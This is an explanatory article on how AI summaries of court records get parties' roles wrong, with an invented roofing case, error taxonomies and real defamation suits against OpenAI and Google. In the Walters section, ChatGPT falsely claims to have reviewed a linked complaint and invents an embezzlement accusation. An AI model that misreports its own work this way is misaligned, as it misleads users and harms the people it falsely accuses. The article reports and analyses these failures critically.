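# Participant errors in AI summaries of legal records: who sued, who was charged, who was named

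## Legal records, grounded summaries and the errors at issue

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can summarize several hundred pages of court documents in a few readable paragraphs. The summary can be fluent and on topic but still be wrong about the people and organizations involved. For example, it may describe a company that sued as the one being sued, or a witness as the accused. A participant error is any statement in a summary that gives a person or organization a different role in the case from the one in the court's documents.

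The U.S. Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms* defines a record as the official account of the proceedings in a case, including the evidence, the exhibits and the pleadings, which are the parties' written statements of their positions. The docket, the court's chronological log, indexes it. Many people contribute to a record. In a civil case, the plaintiff's side writes the complaint, which opens the case and sets out the wrongs the defendant allegedly committed, and the defendant's side writes an answer. Judges write orders and opinions, and a court reporter transcribes the proceedings word for word. The record of a prosecution for a serious crime usually includes an indictment, the formal charge issued by a grand jury. A sentence from a record may therefore be an accusation, a denial or a ruling, and often a reader can tell which only from where it appears in the file.

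Records are also long. *Multi-LexSum* (Shen, Lo and colleagues, 2022) contains expert-written summaries of about 4,500 US civil rights lawsuits. The source documents averaged over 75,000 words a case, even after the summarizers had selected the few that mattered most. A typical summary took an expert one to four hours.

The parties to a lawsuit can change as it proceeds, since plaintiffs may amend a complaint to add or drop parties. In one lawsuit that Shen and colleagues reproduce, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued Ford on behalf of thirteen Black individuals over an apprenticeship test. The individuals brought a separate class action, and the court joined the two cases. The question "Who sued Ford?" therefore has two correct answers, and the plaintiff in the agency's suit was not the injured party.

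### The Alder Roofing record

In an invented case, Alder Roofing sued a customer, Mara Finch, for $48,000 in unpaid invoices. Finch counterclaimed for negligent work. She also brought a claim against Dunmore Supply, the supplier of the roofing materials, arguing that it should cover part of whatever she had to pay Alder. The court found for Finch and awarded her $30,000 against Alder, and Alder appealed. In a separate criminal case, the State charged Alder's estimator, Paul Reyes, with forging invoices. The office manager, Leo Grant, testified. The court acquitted Reyes.

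In linguistics, the agent is the one who does what a verb describes, and the patient is the one to whom it is done.

| | Event | Agent | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suit for $48,000 in unpaid invoices | Alder Roofing | Mara Finch |
| 2 | Counterclaim for negligent work | Mara Finch | Alder Roofing |
| 3 | Third-party claim | Mara Finch | Dunmore Supply |
| 4 | Award of $30,000 to Finch | The court | Alder Roofing |
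| 5 | Appeal against the judgment | Alder Roofing | Mara Finch |
| 6 | Charge of forging invoices (ended in acquittal) | The State | Paul Reyes |
| 7 | Testimony in the criminal case | Leo Grant | None |

A few of these entries involve a choice. Strictly, Alder appealed a judgment and not a person, but Finch is listed as the patient because she has to answer the appeal. The award has a patient who pays and a beneficiary who collects, and a summary can swap them as easily as it can swap plaintiff and defendant. The acquittal is in the same row as the charge because it is the outcome of that charge.

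Agent and patient differ from subject and object. "Alder sued Finch" and "Finch was sued by Alder" have different subjects but report the same event, with Alder as the agent. "Alder sued Finch" and "Alder was sued by Finch" report opposite events, even though the names are in the same order and only "was" and "by" have been added. A check limited to whether the right names appear, or whether they appear in the right order, will miss this reversal.

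The counterclaim adds another difficulty, because whether a sentence has the roles right can depend on which event it describes. "Finch sued Alder" is wrong about event 1, but someone could defend it as a loose description of event 2. "Finch sued Alder for $48,000 in unpaid invoices" cannot be defended that way, because the sum and the reason tie it to event 1.

### Party labels

Court documents often replace names with labels that indicate both an event and a party's role in it. "Plaintiff" means the party who sues (the agent), and "defendant" means the party who is sued (the patient).

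| Label | Meaning | In the Alder record |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | The one who files a civil lawsuit | Alder |
| Defendant | The one whom the plaintiff sues | Finch |
| Counterclaimant | A defendant who makes a claim against the plaintiff in return | Finch |
| Third-party defendant | An outsider whom a defending party brings into the case | Dunmore |
| Appellant | The party who asks a higher court to review the decision | Alder |
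| Respondent, or appellee | The party who opposes the appeal | Finch |
| Accused | The person whom the State charges with a crime | Reyes |
| Witness | A person who gives testimony | Grant |

"Defendant" is the word in the table most likely to mislead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Legal Terms Glossary* defines it as both the person complained against in a civil suit and the person accused of the crime in a criminal case. Finch and Reyes are therefore both defendants, but nobody has accused Finch of a crime, so "accused" is the safer word for Reyes.

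One party can hold several labels at once. Federal Civil Rule 14, as printed in Justia's *Rule 14. Third-Party Practice*, lets a defending party bring in an outsider who may be liable to it for all or part of the claim it faces. The defending party is then called a "third-party plaintiff". Finch is therefore a defendant, a counterclaimant and a kind of plaintiff in the same lawsuit. Alder could have done the same. Under the D.C. Courts' *Civil Rule 14. Third Party Practice*, a plaintiff who faces a claim may bring in a third party wherever a defendant could, and a third-party defendant may bring in a fourth party. A summary that reports "the plaintiff's claim against Dunmore" uses a word that appears in the file but attaches it to the wrong company.

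Appeals change the labels again, because appellate labels depend on who lost in the lower court, not on who started the case. Alder lost and appealed, so the plaintiff is now the appellant and the defendant is the respondent. If Finch had lost and appealed, Alder would be both the plaintiff and the respondent. When both sides appeal, the federal rule in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 28.1. Cross-Appeals* makes whoever files first the appellant, or the plaintiff from the lower court if both file on the same day. On the Third Circuit's *Entry of Appearance* form, lawyers must give their client's role "IN THIS COURT".

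"Respondent" also has a second use. One New Jersey Courts page, titled *Respondent*, defines it as the party against whom someone files an appeal. Another of the courts' pages with the same title defines it as the other party in a petitioner's court action, "also called a defendant". A model or person who reads "respondent" as "defendant" will be right in only some files.

Courts know that these words confuse people. Under the federal appellate rule in Justia's *Rule 28*, lawyers should minimize "appellant" and "appellee" and use the parties' names, their lower-court designations or descriptions such as "the employee". The summarizers whose work Shen and colleagues collected follow similar guidance and describe the parties by more than their role in the case. Names are the better default for summaries of the Alder record, with a label added only where the reader needs one.

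### Grounded summaries and retrieval

A grounded summary is one that a model writes from supplied source text rather than from what it learned in training. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), *FACTS Grounding*, a benchmark for this skill, gives a model a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from that document. For a short record, a user can paste in the full text. For a long record or a large collection of cases, developers commonly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for relevant passages and a model writes from them.

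*RAGTrace* (2025) divides the process into three steps:

1. **Indexing.** Software cuts the documents into passages, or chunks. A second model, the embedding model, turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. **Retrieval.** The system turns the user's question into a vector too, scores every chunk for similarity to it and keeps the best few.
3. **Generation.** The system puts those chunks into the prompt alongside the question, and the language model writes its answer.

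Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and scored each by the inner product of its vector and the question's, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. In training, the model received the top five or ten chunks. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking* (2026) still describes the same sequence of encoding, searching and writing. At 100 words a chunk, a 75,000-word court record becomes 750 chunks, and a model that receives ten of them writes from less than 1.5% of the file. Larger chunks and longer prompts raise that share, but chunks are still selected by similarity of meaning. Alder's claim and Finch's counterclaim concern the same roof, so a search for one may return the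 other.

A model that retrieves passages can still answer from what it learned in training. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. This is useful for trivia, but it also means that a name from outside the file can enter a summary of a court record. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) singles out summarization and RAG as settings where the supplied text may conflict with what a model learned in training.

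### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and factual accuracy with a news story about London's mayoral election. The article never gave the year of the election, but one model's summary added "2016", which was correct. Maynez and colleagues call true information that is absent from the source a factual hallucination.

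*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) puts the distinction into symbols, which adapt easily to a court record. Let *R* be the record and *c* a claim, meaning one checkable statement from the summary. In that paper's notation, *R* ⊨ *c* means that *R* entails *c*, or gives enough evidence to conclude it. There are three possibilities:

- *R* ⊨ *c*: the record supports the claim ("Alder appealed").
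- *R* ⊨ ¬*c*: the record contradicts it ("Finch appealed").
- Neither holds: the claim is an addition ("Finch is a schoolteacher").

Faithfulness does not depend on whether *c* is true in the world. Finch may well teach school, but the third sentence would still be unfaithful. If Reyes did forge the invoices and the State failed to prove it, "Reyes forged the invoices" would be true, but no faithful summary could contain it. Conversely, if the docket gives the wrong date for a hearing, a faithful summary repeats the mistake.

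Maynez and colleagues thought a summary could include facts from outside its source if they were accurate and improved the summary, which seems right for a sports report. But their own results are a reason for caution, because over 90% of the additions that the article did not support were erroneous in the news summaries they studied. Those systems were far weaker than today's, so the figure doesn't indicate current error rates. The stronger objection, specific to law, is that someone reading a summary of a court record wants to know what the parties alleged and what the court decided, and an addition about a named person, even a true one, appears to be part of that.

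*Averaging Bias* (2026) contains a usable test, written as instructions to a model that grades summaries one sentence at a time. A sentence passes only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Paraphrase is fine, and doubtful sentences fail. Copying does not guarantee a pass, since *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) demonstrates that sentences copied whole from a source can still mislead when placed together. For example, "Leo Grant testified" and "The court acquitted him" both appear in the Reyes file, but side by side they wrongly imply that Grant was the defendant.

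### Five kinds of participant error

The five kinds of error below are a working classification for legal records. They draw on published taxonomies of summary errors but are not an established standard. Each example of a wrong sentence is about the Alder record.

| Kind | Definition | Wrong sentence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role reversal | Two parties change places | "Mara Finch sued Alder Roofing for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." | Alder sued Finch |
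| Party substitution | Someone else from the same record takes a party's place | "The State charged Leo Grant with forging invoices." | The State charged Reyes; Grant testified |
| Outside insertion | Someone whom the record does not name enters the case | "The State charged Alder's owner, Simon Vale, with forging invoices." | No Simon Vale appears in the record |
| Status error | The right person has the wrong legal standing | "The court convicted Paul Reyes of forging invoices." | The court acquitted Reyes |
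| Speaker error | A statement goes to the wrong voice | "The court held that Finch owed Alder $48,000." | Alder alleged it; the court found for Finch |

A wrong amount or date is a different kind of error. "Alder sued Finch for $84,000" is unfaithful because the amount is wrong, but it identifies the plaintiff and defendant correctly.

Speaker errors are the easiest to overlook, because a summary may copy a statement exactly but attribute it to the wrong person. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of RAG on Canadian case law, one generated answer presented a judge's real words as the majority opinion, though they came from a minority opinion and were not the law.

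## Public cases in which an AI summary accused the wrong party

Several people and companies have sued because an AI summary assigned them someone else's role in a legal case. Their lawsuits contain details that are otherwise hard to get, such as the exact wording of the summary, the pages it cited and, in one case, logs of the conversations. We can't use these lawsuits to tell how common the errors are, because people sue only over mistakes they notice and object to. Much of the detail comes from one side's filings.

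### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and several others sued the attorney general of Washington State, alleging that his office had violated their civil and constitutional rights while investigating them. The same day, Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, asked ChatGPT about the complaint in two separate conversations. The details below come from OpenAI's (2024) brief seeking judgment without a trial in the defamation suit that followed. OpenAI is a party to that suit, but its brief cites logs of both conversations.

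In the first conversation, Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint. ChatGPT summarized them accurately, with the attorney general as the one being sued.

Riehl then started a new conversation and supplied only a link to the complaint. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access and limited knowledge of events after 2021. Its answers became more specific as Riehl persisted:

1. ChatGPT replied that it could not retrieve documents and suggested consulting a lawyer.
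2. Riehl sent the link again with no other text. ChatGPT apologized, claimed to have reviewed the document and described a lawsuit over embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, whom it did not name.
3. Riehl asked whether it could read the link. ChatGPT answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters.
4. Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters. ChatGPT produced one, in which Walters held both financial posts.

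Walters is a radio host and a spokesperson for the foundation. He never held either post the summary gave him, and the complaint had nothing to do with him. This error is an outside insertion, as defined in the previous section, and the summary left out the real defendant.

The follow-up questions did not help verify the answer. ChatGPT gave a case number from an unrelated case. When Riehl objected that the answer had nothing to do with the document, ChatGPT replied that the document seemed to be a genuine complaint against Walters by Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's head.

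The link contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", which may have been the only information the model had about the document. That would explain why the answer had the right organization and type of document but got everything else wrong. Walters's name probably came from training data, where he and the foundation would often appear together.

This is about as close as a real incident gets to a controlled comparison of one model with and without the text, since the user, day and lawsuit were the same. But there was only one conversation of each kind, and the requests were worded differently. The missing text made it possible for the model to invent the accusation, but not inevitable, since the accusation did not recur when Riehl and Walters re-entered the same prompts the next day. Pasting in the text does not guarantee a correct summary either. OpenAI's own expert acknowledged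 that all the major models could generate information that contradicted their source material.

ChatGPT's first reply was the right one. Newer systems can often open links, but a link may still fail, for example because the court's website requires a login. If it does, the system should stop and report the failure.

Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023, and a Georgia court ruled for the company on May 19, 2025. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, sets out the grounds:

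- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had received repeated warnings about errors and did not believe the accusation.
- **No fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he could not.
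- **No damages.** Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm.

Nobody disputed that the summary was wrong. OpenAI won largely because the one person who read it knew it was wrong. Someone who needs a summary because they haven't read the complaint is less able to recognize such an error.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

In the Walters case, the model had no document to work from. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results, link to web pages as their sources, but Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, alleges that they still wrongly accused it.

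Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), which includes its complaint, dates the discovery to around September 2, 2024. Employees found an Overview reporting that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices. It cited four sources, and the complaint goes through them one by one:

- A *Minnesota Star Tribune* article about hidden fees in solar sales did not report any such lawsuit against Wolf River.
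- A customer review on Angie's List did not mention one either.
- A publication by the attorney general, dated April 26, 2022, listed ten parties to a lawsuit. Wolf River was not one of them, and its name appeared nowhere in the document.
- An article from a local radio station did not mention Wolf River at all.

KROC-AM News reported that Attorney General Keith Ellison had sued four solar sales companies based in Utah, along with three executives and several lenders. The *Complaint* (2022) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office names the same four companies. In *Attorney General Ellison sues solar lenders over $35M in deceptive hidden fees* (2024), the office announced a separate case against four lenders. Wolf River is not a defendant in either lawsuit, and it says it does not make loans.

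Different searches produced different Overviews, and two of them can be matched to these real cases.

| Overview, as quoted in Wolf River's complaint | Real lawsuit | Companies the attorney general sued |
|---|---|---|
| In 2022, the attorney general sued Wolf River "along with other solar companies" | Filed April 25, 2022, over deceptive sales of solar panels | Brio Energy, Bello Solar Energy, Avolta Power, Sunny Solar Utah and their partner lenders |
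| In March 2024, he sued "several solar lending companies, including Wolf River Electric" | Announced March 8, 2024, over hidden loan fees | GoodLeap, Sunlight Financial, Solar Mosaic and Dividend Solar Finance |

Both Overviews named the wrong defendant, the detail that mattered most to Wolf River. The plaintiff, the year and much of what they reported about the allegations were correct, so a reader who checked only those details would have missed the error.

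*Attorney General Ellison takes actions to protect consumers from deceptive conduct* (2024) reported that the attorney general's lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 had ended in consent judgments (judgments the parties agree to) against solar panel installers and their owners and lenders, and had recovered more than $300,000 for consumers. Another Overview repeated this wording almost exactly, but placed it directly after a sentence that listed Wolf River among the lenders sued. Wolf River argues that the combination implied it had been found liable. The sentence about the judgments was accurate on its own, but its placement made it misleading, as with the invented pair of sentences about Leo Grant in the previous section.

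One Overview also misstated the status of the 2022 case, even for the real defendants. It described the case as "still ongoing", but the attorney general's office reports that it won a judgment about a year after filing.

The simplest explanation for Wolf River's name appearing in the Overview is that the user supplied it. Google's autocomplete suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit", and a search engine given those words will find some pages about the company and others about solar lawsuits. On this explanation, the model combined the two. But the false claim may also have been on the web already. In March 2025, Google's results for the company included a Reddit comment saying that the attorney general was suing it. The comment dated from about September 2024, the month employees noticed the Overview, so it could be a source of the error or a product of it.

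This error is an outside insertion if the record is only the attorney general's lawsuits, which do not name Wolf River. If the record is everything the search returned, including the customer reviews, the error looks more like a party substitution, because the company's name appeared in those results but in connection with a different matter.

No ruling reported so far has settled the dispute. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. On January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline (Reason, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). That decision did not address whether the Overviews were defamatory. Unlike Walters, Wolf River claims specific losses, including a $150,000 contract that a customer cancelled after reading about the supposed lawsuit. It has estimated its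 total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

### The Munich ruling

In Germany, the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond sued Google in Munich over the AI Overview that appeared when users searched for either company's name with the word "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that the Overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices, such as subscription traps. The court found that nobody had accused the two publishers of misconduct. The Overview had confused them with other companies suspected of fraud.

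This is another outside insertion, although the underlying material was about suspected fraud and not necessarily a court case. The search term made the problem worse than in the Wolf River case, because "scam" was itself an accusation as well as a prompt to search for one.

The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in 2026, but the company did not correct the information, according to ASIS International (2026), which cites press coverage. The court held Google responsible and ordered it to remove the statements or pay a fine. Google announced on June 12, 2026, that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling*, Reuters).

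### Keene v. Google

Wolf River and the Munich publishers were not involved in the events that the Overviews described. James Keene was involved in a criminal case, but not in the role he says Google gave him.

According to a September 14, 2026 ruling quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to work as an FBI informant in prison and gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was ultimately convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene's memoir about the experience became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

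Keene alleges that at least four Overviews made false statements about him between May 24 and June 27, 2025:

| Search | Alleged statement about Keene |
|---|---|
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving life without parole "for multiple convictions" |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | Serving life without parole "for the murders of three women" |
| "Jimmy Keene net worth" | "Convicted of drug trafficking" |
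| "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" | Serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina |

Each Overview cited a Wikipedia page that, according to Keene, did not contain the false statement.

Keene did not receive the life sentence. It was most likely Hall's, since he was the man convicted in the same story. If so, the error is a party substitution, with the informant put in the place of the man he informed on. It would be a full role reversal only if the Overviews had also described Hall as the informant, and none of the statements at issue does that. The drug-trafficking statement is much closer to the truth, because Keene pleaded guilty. At most it is a status error, because it leaves out the expungement.

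Judge Thomas Durkin allowed the case to proceed on the three life-sentence statements. Google had relied on the Walters judgment, but Durkin found the situations very different. The journalist in Walters had deliberately asked a chatbot to produce a piece of work and had received many signs that it was unreliable, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts.

Google also argued that users could have checked the linked Wikipedia page. Durkin answered that a link makes a statement look already verified, so many readers will not open it. That reasoning applies to any summary with citations. At this stage, the judge had to assume that Keene's factual allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that they are. The parties still dispute whether Google displayed a warning about mistakes.

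Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a blog's account of the filing, lists further alleged statements:

- On June 15, 2026, an Overview again placed Keene in Butner, serving life without parole.
- On July 8, another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer".
- On September 27, he was a "former drug-dealing kingpin".
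- On September 28, he had received ten years for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy".

Keene denies ever selling guns or facing a weapons charge. If the quotations are accurate, the later errors are mostly of a different kind. The September 28 statement identifies the right person and sentence length but adds weapons to the offense, an error that is harder to spot than a claim that a free man is serving a life sentence.

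The alleged return of the Butner statement is more worrying. Keene says that he complained to Google three times in 2025, that it apologized each time, and that the same error came back a year later. Because an Overview is generated text, removing one wrong answer does not ensure that the next one will be right. As of October 15, 2026, Google had not responded to the amended complaint, and the allegations remain unproven.

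Microsoft's Copilot made a related mistake about Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, describing him as the offender in crimes he had covered. His name would have appeared with those crimes many times because he wrote the articles about them. The error is an outside insertion if compared with a court file on the same crimes, which would have no reason to name him, but it is closer to a substitution if compared with his articles, because Copilot put the reporter in place of the accused.

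## How to classify a participant error

One error can fit two labels, as the one about Martin Bernklau does. Two annotators (people who label the mistakes in summaries) may therefore label the same mistake differently, which affects any count of errors. Researchers have published several taxonomies, or sets of categories, for factual errors in summaries. The ones below come from work on news and conversations, and the next section covers the separate categories used in studies of legal summaries.

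### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

The simplest way to classify an error is by where the wrong content came from. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if the summary misrepresents material from the source, and extrinsic if it adds material that a reader could not infer from the source. Their example about London's mayoral election contains both. One system described Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor, but not that he had held it. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" instead of Zac Goldsmith, the candidate's name, which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not appear in the article.

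Role reversals and party substitutions are intrinsic errors because every name in them comes from the record. Outside insertions are extrinsic. Status errors and speaker errors are usually intrinsic. The description "former London mayor" is a kind of status error.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark summaries of 500 BBC articles, and counted an error only where all three marked the same word. The four systems made intrinsic errors, which distort the source, in 17–20% of summaries, and extrinsic errors, which add unsupported information, in 63–72%. The rates for the journalists' own summaries were 7.4% and 73.1%. The journalists' extrinsic rate is high because each "summary" was the article's opening sentence, which often contains facts that the rest of the article leaves out. Systems trained on those pairs learned from thousands of examples of unsupported additions. The intrinsic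 rates are more informative, since the systems distorted the source more than twice as often as the journalists did.

Splitting errors into intrinsic and extrinsic helps find their causes. Maynez and colleagues suspect that intrinsic errors come from a model reading the document poorly, and extrinsic errors from a model writing as if it had no document. The split is too coarse for counting participant errors, though, because a date copied from the wrong paragraph is also an intrinsic error.

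A repair can also change an error's type. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes software that replaces names absent from the source with names that appear in it. When the software picked the wrong name, an extrinsic error became an intrinsic one. Sometimes the source contained no correct replacement. If such software replaced Simon Vale, the invented owner in the earlier example, with Leo Grant, the summary would contain fewer outside names but would now accuse a real witness.

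When a model uses retrieval, the annotator also has to decide what counts as the source. If the model receives only passages about the civil suit and still names Paul Reyes, the name is extrinsic to those passages but not to the record. The full record is the better standard for participant errors, because that is what the summary is supposed to report. Recording whether the name was in the retrieved passages still helps to locate the fault.

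### The FRANK typology

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, proposed a finer classification with three levels:

- Semantic frame errors occur within a single event. A semantic frame is a schematic description of an event, with a predicate (usually the verb) and its participants.
- Discourse errors occur in the connections between statements.
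- Content verifiability errors are statements that an annotator cannot check against the source.

The levels contain seven error types, plus "other". Annotators applied them to 2,250 machine-written summaries. Five systems summarized 250 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* in about three sentences each, and four systems summarized 250 BBC articles in one sentence each. For each label, the last two columns give its lowest and highest share of any one system's errors.

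| Level | Error type | What is wrong | CNN and *Daily Mail* | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Predicate | The verb or relation does not match the source | 4–11% | 10–16% |
| Semantic frame | Entity | A main participant in the event, or an attribute of one, is wrong | 25–56% | 24–32% |
| Semantic frame | Circumstance | The time, place, manner or degree of certainty is wrong | 0–13% | 11–23% |
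| Discourse | Coreference | A pronoun or similar reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing | 15–39% | 0–1% |
| Discourse | Discourse link | Statements have the wrong order in time or the wrong causal link | 0–9% | 0–1% |
| Content verifiability | Out of article | The information is not in the source | 4–17% | 34–45% |
| Content verifiability | Grammatical | The sentence is too badly formed to have a clear meaning | 10–24% | 1–13% |

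A system's shares can add up to more than 100% because one sentence could have several labels. The BBC summaries were each one sentence long, so they had almost no discourse errors.

These shares are dated, since none of the systems is newer than 2020, and 43% of the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries and 92% of the BBC ones contained an error. One trend may still be of interest. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, an early system made errors in about three quarters of its summaries, and BART, one of the newest, in about a quarter. Entity errors fell from 46% to 25% of all errors, while coreference errors rose from 15% to 33%. As the systems improved, their ability to name the right person improved faster than their ability to use "he" and "she" correctly.

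Pagnoni and colleagues measured agreement among annotators with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three annotators reached 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 0.39 on the type of error, even for sentences that all three considered wrong. The majority's judgments of whether a sentence was wrong closely matched an expert's, with a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of 201 sentences, but that comparison didn't cover the type of error. A count of all errors is therefore more dependable than a breakdown by type.

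Coreference errors were the easiest to miss. When two annotators chose that label and the third disagreed, the third had marked the sentence as correct in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues also saw annotators in practice sessions overlook a "he" or "they" that referred to nobody in the summary. The annotators had just read the article, so they knew who was meant and filled in the name without realizing it. An annotator who has just read a court file could likewise overlook a "the respondent" that the summary never identifies.

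### Participant errors under FRANK

FRANK divides participant errors among several categories. A wrong name is an entity error, a misread "she" or "the respondent" is a coreference error, and a person who isn't in the record is an out-of-article error.

Reversed roles can be harder to classify. If a summary changes "Alder Roofing sued Mara Finch" to "Alder Roofing was sued by Mara Finch", the error should count as an entity error, because Pagnoni and colleagues include swaps of agent and patient in that category. But only the verb phrase has changed, so an annotator may reasonably choose predicate error.

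The same problem arises with substitutions, where the label can depend on which passage the annotator looks up first. An annotator who checks "The State charged Leo Grant with forging invoices" against the record's account of the charge will mark the person as wrong. An annotator who starts with the record's account of Grant, who testified, will mark the verb as wrong instead.

The categories also include errors that aren't participant errors. Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate an entity error with a sentence that names the COVID-19 vaccine where the article named the Ebola vaccine, which changes nobody's role. The entity error figures therefore can't serve as an estimate of participant errors, even for the systems of that time.

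### Swapped speakers in dialogue research

Conversations, like court transcripts, involve several people who talk to and about each other, and researchers who study conversation summaries have paid more attention to who did what. *CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) has a category called "wrong reference error". One of its examples is a role reversal, in which the summary says "Darlene asked Mohit about the test" when Mohit had asked Darlene. The category also includes pronouns that point to the wrong person, so it combines errors that FRANK separates. In a small trial with 19 conversations, wrong references and missing information together made up about 45% of all errors.

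*Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) again has separate categories for wrong subjects or objects and for pronoun errors. Wang and colleagues studied 150 chat conversations, each with four machine-written summaries and one written by a person. More than 35% of the machine-written summaries contained an error, and wrong subjects or objects were one of the two most common types. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conversations scattering information across speakers and turns, which makes it hard to work out "who" and "whom".

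Tang and colleagues' definitions compare a machine's summary with a human-written one rather than with the conversation, but about 17% of the human-written summaries were also wrong. For court cases, the annotator should therefore compare the summary with the record rather than with another summary.

*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts summary errors into two levels, one for the structure of the conversation and one for the content of each turn. The first level has a separate category, "speaker misattribution", for summaries that swap the speakers or refer to the wrong one. In the paper's example, a person says that a recipe sounds "very yummy" and the summary credits the remark to the AI assistant.

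Annotators checked 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an assistant, written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Most types of hallucination appeared in about 15–30% of the summaries. Speaker misattribution and wrongly ordered turns together affected 24%, so misattribution alone affected at most 24%. The conversations were far simpler than the Alder record, with only two speakers, labelled "Human" and "Assistant", but Llama 3.3 is also well behind today's leading models. The result shows that a fluent modern model can still confuse two speakers, but it doesn't measure how often a current one would confuse the parties to a lawsuit.

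Giving the error its own category does not make it easy to detect. When Ramnath and colleagues asked AI models to find speaker misattribution, GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73% in balanced accuracy. This is the average of the success rates on summaries with and without the error, so guessing would score 50%.

Another category from Ramnath and colleagues, "viewpoint distortion", is at least as relevant to law. It means presenting a speaker's statement as fact, and they found it in 20.8% of the summaries. They do not count it as a hallucination, because it is acceptable when little is at stake, but they consider it a problem in conversations such as those between a bank and its client. It is always a problem in a summary of a lawsuit, because much of the record consists of claims that the other side denies. Under the five working kinds, it is a speaker error in which the summary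 omits the speaker.

Newer models also make a type of error that earlier taxonomies did not include. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) reports that GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, often drew plausible conclusions that the conversation did not fully support. Older systems did not do this, so the study added a category called "contextual inference". For example, a summary of the Alder record might state that Leo Grant reported Reyes to the police. This is a natural guess about an office manager who testifies in a forgery case, but nothing in the record supports it.

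### Six sentences from the Alder record

The table applies these labels to six wrong summaries of the Alder record.

| | Wrong summary | What the record contains | Origin | FRANK type | Working kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Alder Roofing was sued by Mara Finch for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." | Alder sued Finch | Intrinsic | Entity | Role reversal |
| 2 | "Alder appealed against Finch. The respondent had sued for $48,000 in unpaid invoices." | Finch is the respondent; Alder had sued | Intrinsic | Coreference | Role reversal |
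| 3 | "Finch brought a third-party claim against Paul Reyes." | Her claim was against Dunmore Supply | Intrinsic | Entity | Party substitution |
| 4 | "The State also charged Alder's accountant, Ruth Pell." | No Ruth Pell appears | Extrinsic | Out of article | Outside insertion |
| 5 | "The court found Paul Reyes guilty of forging invoices." | The court acquitted him | Intrinsic | Predicate | Status error |
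| 6 | "Dunmore Supply was liable for part of whatever Finch owed Alder." | Finch argued this | Intrinsic | Circumstance | Speaker error |

The six errors fall under five FRANK types. Sentences 1 and 2 both falsely state that Alder's customer sued, but they have different FRANK labels. Sentences 1 and 3 share a label, although one swaps two parties and the other brings in a man from a different case. A count of FRANK types therefore cannot be converted into a count of role reversals.

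The label for sentence 6 is the least certain. The sentence states an argument as fact, which makes it a circumstance error under Pagnoni and colleagues' scheme, because they count modality (whether something is so or only may be so) among the circumstances of an event. Another annotator could call it an out-of-article error, because the record contains no finding about Dunmore's liability. The annotators in Pagnoni and colleagues' study often confused these two types.

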